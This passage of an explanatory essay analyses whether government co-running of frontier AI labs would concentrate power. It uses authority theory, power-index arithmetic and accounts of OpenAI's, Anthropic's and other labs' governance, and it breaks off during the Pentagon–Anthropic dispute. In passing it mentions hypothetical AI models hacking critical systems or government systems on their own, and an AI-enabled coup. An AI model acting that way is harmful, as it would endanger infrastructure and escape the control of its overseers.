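# Would governments co-running frontier AI labs change who holds power inside them?

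## What the question means and how concentration of power can be measured

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are the best-known American examples. Private parties own all of them, and their executives and directors decide, within the law, what to build, when to release it and who may use it. Governments already buy from these companies and test some of their models.

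In a co-run lab, government officials would share in the lab's own decisions, which could happen through contracts, release approvals, shares, board seats or outright ownership. People disagree about how this would affect power inside the lab. Some expect that adding another party with a veto would make it harder for one person to control the lab. Others expect the state and the chief executive to end up deciding together, without needing to satisfy the directors, investors, suppliers and staff whom a lab's leaders have to satisfy today.

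### From a forecast to talk of state shares

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the best-known version of the idea of a government AI project in a 165-page essay in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He had then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), called the essay provocative and noted how much of it rested on speculation.

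In *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would be the most powerful military technology, and that no government would leave it to a start-up. He expected the US government to act late and then suddenly, as it did over Covid in March 2020. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs.

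He thought the government's relationship with the labs might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or take the form of a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government. He did not expect soldiers to take over the offices. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner's case for this is partly about power. He thought it reckless to leave such a weapon under the sole command of a chief executive. He argued that courts, constitutions and generals' refusal to obey illegal orders had restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs had collapsed at their first test. He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days. But he also objected to leaving such a weapon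 with a nonprofit board, which he compared to letting one seize the nuclear arsenal, even though a board that can overrule or dismiss a chief executive is a check on one-person rule. So his complaint is more about the quality of the chain of command than the number of people who have to agree. A government chain of command could be more legitimate than a company's and still require fewer people to agree. He wrote that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would operate.

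*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such an effort, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before the essay made it mainstream. It also cites a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

In 2026 the discussion turned to government stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, payable in stock, while people in the industry floated stakes of 1–5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in the same week of June that Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, had warned his peers that momentum lay with those who want to nationalise the labs. President Trump told TIME in late September that he would not nationalise them but "might" take stakes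 in them, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Aschenbrenner's dates have not yet arrived, and Trump has so far ruled out nationalisation, the most drastic version of what Aschenbrenner described. The milder versions remain possible, and their effect on power depends on terms that nobody has published. Half of a company's voting stock could give the government control, while 5% would give it very little say unless the stake came with special rights.

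### What counts as co-running

A government can regulate a lab, buy from it or own part of it without co-running it. A regulator sets rules from outside, and the lab makes its own choices within them. A buyer decides whether to sign a contract and how to use what it has bought. An owner has a claim on the company's value and gets whatever votes its shares carry.

These categories overlap, though. A regulator that has to approve each release can veto releases, so it co-runs the lab for that one kind of decision. A purchase can also lead to a dispute about control. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military but refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that dispute as one over who sets the limits on a model's use. A state's control also may not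 match the size of its stake. It may hold shares without votes, or a golden share, which carries a veto over named decisions whatever its size.

The Cairo Review essay warns that the word "nationalisation" can hide as much as it explains, and outlines a series of stages instead. The first is visibility, through reporting and model evaluations. The second is conditional permission, in which officials have a say over certain deployments and over dangerous capabilities. The third is operational integration, which involves classified development work, government direction of computing capacity, and secure facilities. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all of these fail or a crisis strikes. By the definition used above, co-running starts at conditional permission. The essay places the United States of mid-2026 mostly short of that stage, and describes its position as "state access without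 formal state control".

To tell where a given arrangement falls, it helps to go through a lab's decisions one at a time. A decision right is the recognised power to make or veto one kind of decision, and six kinds matter most for power:

- Training: whether to start a large training run, on how many chips and to what end. This settles what the lab will be able to do months later.
- Internal use: what staff may do with a finished model before anyone outside has it, including having it write code for its successor. Outsiders see little of this.
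- Release: whether and when customers get the model, and with what safeguards.
- Access: who may use a model that the lab withholds from the general public. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.
- Custody of the weights: who holds the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without asking the lab.
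- Appointing and dismissing the chief executive, which bears on all the rest.

A government can hold one of these rights without the others. A defence ministry might have a copy of the weights on its own machines but no say in who runs the company. A government with a board seat might help choose the chief executive but never learn what staff do with an unreleased model.

### Formal and real authority

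A party can have the right to make a decision without effectively controlling it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right formal authority and the effective control real authority, and they attribute the gap to information.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate, for instance a board and a chief executive. The subordinate searches for a good project and proposes one. The superior can always overrule him, but to do so sensibly she has to find out for herself which projects are good, and that costs effort. Let $E$ be the probability that she is informed and $e$ the probability that he is. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth $B$ to her. An uninformed one accepts his proposal, because picking blindly could turn out worse, and on average she then gets $\alpha B$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his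 favourite suits her. Her payoff, after the cost $g_P(E)$ of informing herself, is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The subordinate gets $b$ from his own favourite and on average $\beta b$ from hers, so that

$$u_A = E\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e).$$

He has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability $(1-E)e$.

In a made-up example, government officials are the superior and a lab's managers are the subordinate. The officials have formal authority over every decision, but they manage to inform themselves about 20% of them, while the managers know what they want in 90% of cases. The officials then make 20% of the decisions. The managers get their own proposal through in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to propose anything.

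Several other results in Aghion and Tirole apply to a co-run lab. Overload and urgency both move real authority downwards, because a superior with too many decisions or too little time ends up endorsing what comes to her. A subordinate also searches less when he expects her to step in more often, since he puts in effort only until its marginal cost reaches $(1-E)b$. In the model, he volunteers background information only if $\beta$ exceeds $e$, that is, if her choices suit him well enough to outweigh the loss of his own freedom. When the two want very different things, an independent agent shares more than a subordinate does. Officials who gain formal authority over a lab that distrusts them could therefore learn less about it than they did as outsiders.

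The superior's power also depends on when she can intervene. If she can reverse a project only after it has begun, and reversing it would be disruptive, she will do so only when the stakes are high. An official who may withdraw a model only after release, once thousands of businesses depend on it, therefore has less power than one whose approval is required before release.

An uninformed superior rubber-stamps a subordinate's proposals because she expects to gain from them on average. Government officials may not expect that of a lab. If they expect its proposals to do harm on average, they would sensibly refuse any they could not understand. Ill-informed officials with a veto might therefore block almost nothing or almost everything, depending on how far they trust the lab.

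### The lab as a coalition

Aghion and Tirole's basic model has two parties, but a lab has many, and an older theory handles that better. The organisation theorist James March described the business firm as a political coalition in 1962, and he and Richard Cyert developed the idea into a general theory in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, a company has no goal of its own. Managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers each want something, and the company pursues the goals they have settled on for now through bargaining. Members stay because they get enough in pay, budgets or promises about policy.

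In *Business Is Not an Interest Group*, Hart (2003) recommends this theory over interest-group theory and standard microeconomics as a basis for studying companies in politics. The choice matters for co-running because if we treat the lab as a single actor facing the state, we can ask which of them gains power, but not what happens to the directors or researchers inside the lab.

A lab's corporate coalition consists of the people and bodies whose agreement its leaders need in practice: directors, large investors, key suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and senior staff. Few of them have a formal vote, but they can still influence decisions. A researcher cannot veto a training run, for example, but the chief executive has to consider researchers' views if enough of them would leave over it. The same is true of an investor whose money the lab needs for its next data centre.

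A member stays in the coalition only as long as the leaders need what that member contributes. Aschenbrenner notes in an aside in Situational Awareness that a chief executive with superintelligence could attempt a coup without his employees' cooperation, since AI would be doing most of their work. A government partner might weaken other members in a similar way. Investors would lose the leverage they get from threatening to leave if public money replaced private capital, and suppliers would lose theirs if the state allocated chips and electricity. The effect on who holds power therefore depends largely on whether the government joins the coalition or replaces some of its members.

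### Two comparisons

Claims that co-running would concentrate or spread power often leave out what they compare it with. One approach is to compare power inside the co-run lab with power inside the same lab under its present corporate coalition, by counting how many parties have to agree to a training run or a release in each case.

The other comparison is across the industry, between several labs taken together and either one co-run lab or a single project that replaces or absorbs the competing labs. Rivalry limits what any leader can do. A chief executive who refuses to serve some group of customers loses them to a competitor, and a researcher who objects to a policy can take a job elsewhere. Rivalry limits caution in the same way. Aschenbrenner argued for a merger partly on the grounds that competing labs might race through the most dangerous period, while a combined effort could use some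 of its lead to work on safety. One can accept that argument and still count a merger as a concentration of power.

The answers to the internal and the industry-wide comparison can point in opposite directions, as a small calculation makes plain.

### Counting power shares

Suppose a lab's decisions need the support of any two of three parties, the chief executive, the board and the key staff. Four groups can then carry a decision: chief executive and board, chief executive and staff, board and staff, and all three together. A party's consent makes the difference when a winning group would lose without it. This is true of both members of each pair, but of nobody in the group of three, because the other two would still win. Each party's consent therefore makes the difference in two cases, which gives six in total.

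A party's power share is its share of all such cases, which game theorists call the normalised Banzhaf index. Here each party has 1/3. Concentration can be measured by squaring the shares and adding them up, as economists do with market shares, which gives 0.33 here. The figure would be 1 if one party decided everything, and it falls as power spreads among more parties.

If every decision also needs a government's consent, the winning groups are the same four with the government added to each. The government is indispensable in all four, and the chief executive, board and staff are each indispensable in two, which makes ten cases. The government's share is therefore 0.4, and each of the others has 0.2. The sum of squares is 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.28, so power is less concentrated than before.

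If the government and the chief executive always vote together, they count as one party, which wins with the support of the board, the staff or both. The pair is indispensable in all three of these winning groups, while the board and the staff are each indispensable in one, so the pair's share is 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each. If the government and the chief executive instead need only each other's consent, each has half.

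| Who decides | Cases in which a party's consent makes the difference | Power shares | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of chief executive, board, staff | 2, 2, 2 | 1/3 each | 0.33 |
| The same, plus a government veto | Government 4; others 2 each | 0.4; 0.2 each | 0.28 |
| Government veto, but government and chief executive always vote together | The pair 3; board 1; staff 1 | 0.6; 0.2; 0.2 | 0.44 |
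| Government and chief executive alone, each with a veto | 1, 1 | 0.5 each | 0.50 |

The drop in the sum of squares from 0.33 to 0.28 deserves some suspicion. Each of the original parties has gone from a third to a fifth, but the government, at 0.4, now has a larger share than anyone had before. Someone who worries about the biggest single holder of power would therefore say that things got worse, even though the sum of squares improved. Both readings are fair, so it helps to know which one an argument relies on.

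The figure rises from 0.28 to 0.44 only because two of the parties have stopped disagreeing. The charter, the contract and the government's veto are the same in both cases, so an outside observer could read every legal document and still not know which figure applied.

The starting point matters just as much. Suppose the chief executive already controls the board, so the two always vote together. They can carry any decision without the staff, and the sum of squares is 1. A government veto lowers it to 0.50. The government and the company's leadership must then agree but need nobody else. That arrangement disperses power considerably if the chief executive ruled alone before, but concentrates it if any two of three parties could decide. Aschenbrenner assumes the chief executive was in sole command.

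The method extends roughly to several labs. Suppose there are three labs of equal weight, each with its own chief executive, board and staff under the two-out-of-three rule. Each of the nine parties has a ninth of the total, and the sum of squares is 0.11. If the same government gets a veto in every lab, it has 0.4 of the total, the other nine parties share 0.6, and the sum rises to 0.20. If the labs then merge into a single project with one chief executive, one board, one staff and the government's veto, the sum reaches 0.28. A government veto can therefore reduce concentration within every lab, from 0.33 to 0.28, while nearly doubling it across the industry. Adding up shares in separate companies' decisions is crude, and the exact figures should not be relied on, but concentration across the industry rises because the same government has a say in every lab.

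### What the count leaves out

The index measures only formal authority. It gives the government 0.4 whether its officials understand the lab's proposals or approve them without understanding them. In the example where officials were informed in one case out of five, the managers got their way most of the time, even though the rule gave them no rights. To tell whether the lab's account of a training run is accurate, a government has to hire or borrow people who could have planned the run themselves.

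It also treats every possible group as equally likely to form. Real boards side with their chief executives far more often than they would by chance, and staff rarely act as a single group.

A count of votes also misses threats, since a party without a vote can still change a decision by what it might do elsewhere. Stan reports Trump's warning that AI companies could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them" if their agents break into government systems. Such a warning can influence the companies even though he has no seat on their boards. Suppliers can exert similar influence. When the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, public reports suggested that Amazon's cloud division had alerted officials to a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The Cairo Review concludes from the episode that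 labs, cloud providers and governments may come to share control over releases. A count of the votes inside Anthropic would have missed both the cloud provider and the government.

Power can also be divided differently for different decisions. A government might hold a veto over releases (0.28 in the example) but not over training (0.33). Averaging the two figures would make little sense, because the rights are not equally important. If the most consequential use of a model happens inside the lab before any release, a veto over releases would come too late to affect it.

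A veto also lets its holder block a decision but not force one. Three parties can form eight possible groups, counting the empty one, and four of these can carry a decision. Adding a government with a veto raises the number of groups to sixteen, but still only four can carry a decision. Action becomes harder, so whatever happens without agreement becomes more secure. If a training run needs everyone's consent to begin, the veto favours caution. If the run continues until the parties agree to stop it, a government whose consent they need can keep it going even when the chief executive, the board and the staff all want it stopped.

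## Who can decide and who can block inside the labs today

None of the leading labs works like the one in the worked examples, where any two of three equal parties could decide. At Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind, one or two founders hold most of the shareholder votes in the parent company, which lets them choose its directors. A nonprofit foundation picks all of OpenAI's directors, a trust picks most of Anthropic's, and no one person has a majority at either lab. The effect of adding a government depends on which of these structures it joins.

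### Labs with a controlling founder

Meta is the simplest case. Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive and chairs its board. His shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, so he has more than half the votes although he owns much less than half the company. The directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then vote them out. By the measure introduced earlier, anyone with a majority of the votes has a power share of 1, whether the majority is 51% or 90%, because the other votes can't change the result.

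xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX merged with it in February 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which put the value of the combined business at $1.25 trillion. Musk runs SpaceX and already held most of its votes before the merger. SpaceX also launches satellites for the Pentagon and astronauts for NASA, so the US government is a large customer of the lab's owner before it has any say in the lab.

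Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no independent board. Its head, Demis Hassabis, reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who can replace him. Pichai answers to directors elected by the shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold more than half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide between them. DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years over a legal structure that would have made them more independent, but Google ended the talks in 2021, as the Wall Street Journal reported at the time.

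A founder who controls the votes still needs engineers, chips and money. But Alphabet and Meta pay for much of their AI work with advertising income, and Google designs its own AI chips, so outside investors and suppliers have less leverage over them than over OpenAI or Anthropic. Departures have done little to restrain Musk either. By mid-February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left, and he controlled the company as firmly as before.

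### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 tested what a board's formal authority is worth when most of the corporate coalition opposes its decision.

A six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time. The three insiders were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. Investors had no vote. Microsoft had invested or promised about $13 billion and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, but it had no board seat.

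On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders, who held four of the board's six votes, dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft's leaders heard the news only shortly before the public did.

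Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 500 of roughly 770 employees had signed when the press first reported the letter, and more than 700 eventually did. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

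On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman regained his board seat only in March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed his dismissal for the new board. Microsoft obtained a non-voting seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

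No court or shareholder overruled the four directors. They could legally have stayed in charge, but the lab would have had hardly any staff.

The directors had also known less about the company than its managers did. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the launch, but Altman had real authority over it because they were uninformed. Dismissing him was one of the few decisions they could make without a proposal from him, and doing it without preparing staff or investors was very disruptive.

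### How staff and Microsoft blocked the board

The staff's threat and Microsoft's offer each made the other more effective. Employees could threaten to leave together because they could go to Microsoft, which had the chips to continue their work and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft would have gained little from hiring two executives if the researchers had stayed at OpenAI.

On paper, the board had a power share of 1 over who ran the company. If in practice a dismissal holds only when the board wants it and either the staff or Microsoft goes along, a rough count gives the board a share of 0.6 and staff and Microsoft 0.2 each. That condition is a guess. Seven hundred employees with such rare skills might well have found jobs without Microsoft, in which case the staff could have blocked the dismissal alone.

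Staff stopped a board from removing a chief executive, which doesn't show that they can stop a chief executive. May 2024 may be a better guide to that. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the Superalignment team, left, and Leike complained in public that safety had come second to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and carried on. But losing two people does much less damage than losing seven hundred, so this doesn't show what a mass revolt against Altman would have achieved.

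The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Presumably some of those who signed were loyal to Altman, some were worried about their shares, and some would have found it awkward to be among the few who hadn't signed. We can't tell from the number of signatures how common each motive was. The motives matter for co-running because a government that paid salaries or bought out shares would change the financial motive but not the loyalty.

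Another board might still be able to remove a popular chief executive. The board in this affair refused to explain itself and went through two interim chief executives in three days. If the directors had published their evidence on the Friday and named a successor whom the researchers respected, they might have kept enough of the staff. The outcome also depended on the lab's need for its researchers, which would lessen if models did more of the research.

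### OpenAI since the reorganisation of 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 and kept its nonprofit in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. At the time of the reorganisation, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI has since raised another $122 billion, which will have reduced the Foundation's and Microsoft's percentages.

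Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes from contracts rather than its 27% stake, which did not give it the right to choose any directors. In the deal that set that stake, OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032.

The Foundation's control is also weaker than it looks on the organisation chart. Its board can dismiss the company's directors, but nearly the same people, including Altman, sit on both boards, so they would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves.

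The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its reorganisation, and in return it made several commitments. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a board member. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

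These officials don't approve individual models, so they are not co-running the lab in the sense used here. But they did secure an internal committee the power to stop releases, a power investors had no reason to want. Governments can therefore create a body inside a lab that can block releases, without taking a seat there themselves. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for a board committee with a similar aim, though the accord is voluntary.

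Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen to the committee if it halted a model the company depended on for revenue. Its members would have the formal right to act, as the four directors did in 2023, but they would depend on the lab's staff for most of what they knew about the model. The undertakings could also change. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, and who said Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

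### Anthropic after its share sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation like OpenAI, but it divides control among more groups. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, it has five classes of shares:

- Class T is a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, and lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.
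- Class F is also a single share. It belongs to a company that seven founders own, and it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Class A is what the public can buy. All Class A shares together have the other 49.9%.
- Class N has the same claim on profits as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. It is mainly for business partners.
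- Class E gives employees other than those founders a vote on a few specified matters.

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of the trust's four seats needs a further approval.

Public shareholders have 49.9% of Anthropic's general vote but no power in it as long as the founders agree. The seven founders hold the other 50.1% through their own company. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each founder has one vote in that company, so any four can direct the 50.1%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the votes of three other founders to do so. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions require more than a simple majority of the founders.

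If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Public shareholders would then decide, though the founders would still have considerable influence through their Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at 3.2% of Class A after the sale, or about 22% for the seven. A dispute among the founders would therefore give outside investors a say for the first time, and each faction would have an interest in settling it before a vote.

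The trust exercises power through its majority on the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves; they can only choose directors who might. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. The charter in force before the sale required Anthropic to notify the trustees in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) interprets this requirement as a way to let the trustees act through their directors to prevent such actions.

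There are five trustee seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Lichtenberg names the four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. What any of them knows about an unreleased model must come largely from Anthropic. They have formal authority over people, which is less demanding than authority over training runs, but they still need to know whether their directors are doing the job well.

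The power of the trust's majority depends on whether its directors vote together. If all four do, they have a power share of 1 on the board and the other three directors have 0. If instead the other three always vote together and the trust's directors each vote independently, the bloc of three has more power than the trust's four directors combined, because it needs only one more vote to reach the four required to pass a motion. The bloc is indispensable in 14 cases, when one, two or three of the trust's directors vote with it. Each of the trust's directors is indispensable in only two cases, when only that director joins the bloc or when all four vote against it. Of the 22 cases in total, the bloc has 64% and each of the trust's directors has 9%, and the sum of the squared shares is 0.44.

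The bloc is plausible. Before the sale, its members would have been Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had elected. At the beginning of October 2026, one of the trust's seats was vacant, and the charter then let Amodei, as chief executive, break ties. So the three directors the trust hadn't chosen could have won an ordinary vote against the three it had. This presumably wouldn't have worked in a vote on dismissing Amodei, because he couldn't break ties where he had a conflict of interest.

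Daniela Amodei, a founder, also sits on the nominations and governance committee, which gets advance notice of new trustees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a report by Reuters, explains that this is allowed because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, and such companies don't need an independent nominating committee. KSL also describes a safety and risk committee of two directors from outside the company, Vas Narasimhan of the drug maker Novartis and Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House, but mentions no right to halt a release like the one OpenAI's committee has.

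Whether anyone can remove or overrule the trust is harder to establish. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors had a "kill switch". loops found no such mechanism in that autumn's charter, which allowed the trust's shares to be converted only with the trust's consent. loops supposed that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not yet public. After the S-1 appeared, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust.

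If thezvi is right, Anthropic has a formal procedure for something like what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's staff and the chief executive's allies had to threaten to destroy the company to defeat the board, while their counterparts at Anthropic could do it by voting. That would make Anthropic more stable, but it would also make the trust a weaker check on the founders in a serious dispute, which is presumably the one situation it exists for.

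The balance of power will shift as founders leave. According to Libnanews, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days after the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire. Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the remaining directors to staggered three-year terms, which make the board slow to take over. So today's founders have more power than their successors will, and the trust may matter more in twenty years than it does now. If the decisive choices about AI come within a few years, the founders' power will matter most.

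### Owners without votes and suppliers with contracts

After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. Those stakes would shrink slightly if the underwriters sold the extra shares available to them. Both companies hold Class N shares, as do the seven companies that bought $26 billion of stock privately alongside the public offering: Google again, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

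Suppliers also have leverage through their contracts. Zinner describes terms that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. AMD, for example, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in stages as Anthropic installed AMD's chips, and paid half of that at the sale. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it. Zinner says the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

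Anthropic's spending commitments also tie it to its suppliers. It has promised to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. It therefore can't threaten to take that spending elsewhere. All three suppliers also develop their own AI models, so they could offer jobs to Anthropic's researchers in a crisis, much as Microsoft did to OpenAI's.

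Investors, by contrast, have just lost some of their influence. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale, on top of the roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of June. It owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from 30 September. Its longer-term commitments come to some $900 billion, but it can operate for some time without raising new money, so it needs its investors' consent for very little. For the same reason, a government could not gain much influence over Anthropic in the near future simply by offering it capital.

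### Whom a government would join

Meta and xAI resemble the earlier example of a chief executive who controls his board. A government veto would halve the sum of squares there, unless the founder and the government always agreed. Adding a government can hardly concentrate formal power further where one man already has all of it, but it could make him harder for outsiders to resist.

A government veto could change the balance of power more on Anthropic's board. In the case above, with a bloc of three directors and four independent ones, the sum of squared power shares is 0.44. If a government that votes independently gets a veto over the board's decisions, its power share is 0.42, the bloc's falls to 0.37 and the sum falls to 0.32. If the government always sides with the bloc, their combined share is 0.79 and the sum rises to 0.63. The trust's four directors could then block the government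 and the bloc only by all voting against them.

People with government careers already hold seats at both divided labs. Anthropic has Liddell, Fontaine and Stubbs, who belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. They may be sympathetic to officials, but no government can instruct or recall them, so each counts as an independent member.

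The table shows who has formal power to decide or block in each lab as of late 2026. It leaves out what staff and suppliers could do by threatening to leave. The last column gives the smallest number of people who could together decide who runs the lab.

| Lab | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Fewest people who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A majority of the directors, whom the Foundation appoints and can replace | The chief executive, the directors, or the Foundation's safety committee | About five directors (four in 2023) |
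| Anthropic | A majority of the directors, most of whom the trust elects and can replace | The chief executive or a majority of the directors | Four directors; the trustees can act only through them |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive can replace the lab's head; directors whom Page and Brin can elect can replace Alphabet's chief executive | The lab's head, Alphabet's chief executive or Alphabet's directors | One for the lab's head; the two founders for control of Alphabet |
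| Meta | Nobody against Zuckerberg's will | Zuckerberg | One |
| xAI | Nobody against Musk's will | Musk | One |

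## Government influence without ownership: contracts, release approvals and voluntary accords

In 2026 the US government changed what some of these labs did without owning any part of them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, who study AI governance, had predicted in 2024 that control would come this way. They thought Aschenbrenner's single project was unlikely because several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion, a takeover would meet enormous legal resistance, and American politicians generally prefer private competition. They instead expected what they called soft nationalisation, in which officials would use one power after another as their security worries grew and turn to outright ownership only as a last resort.

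Cheng and Katzke sorted these powers into thirteen sets. A government could monitor or direct a lab's daily work, limit what it trains, ration its computing power, restrict whom it sells to, vet its staff, keep its research secret, impose security rules, buy its shares or put a special tax on its profits. Because each power works separately, officials could control a model's military uses and leave the commercial product alone.

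The obstacles to a takeover would matter less to a badly frightened government, which could change the law and raise the money. Nothing in 2026 frightened Washington that much, so the year is only a partial test of the prediction. The account also treats each lab as a single party, so it can show that the government gained and Anthropic lost, but not whether the loss fell on the chief executive, the directors or the researchers.

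### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to include permission for "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic had ruled out, but it objected to a supplier having the right to refuse.

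Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as indispensable and the second treated it as a danger. He refused on 26 February.

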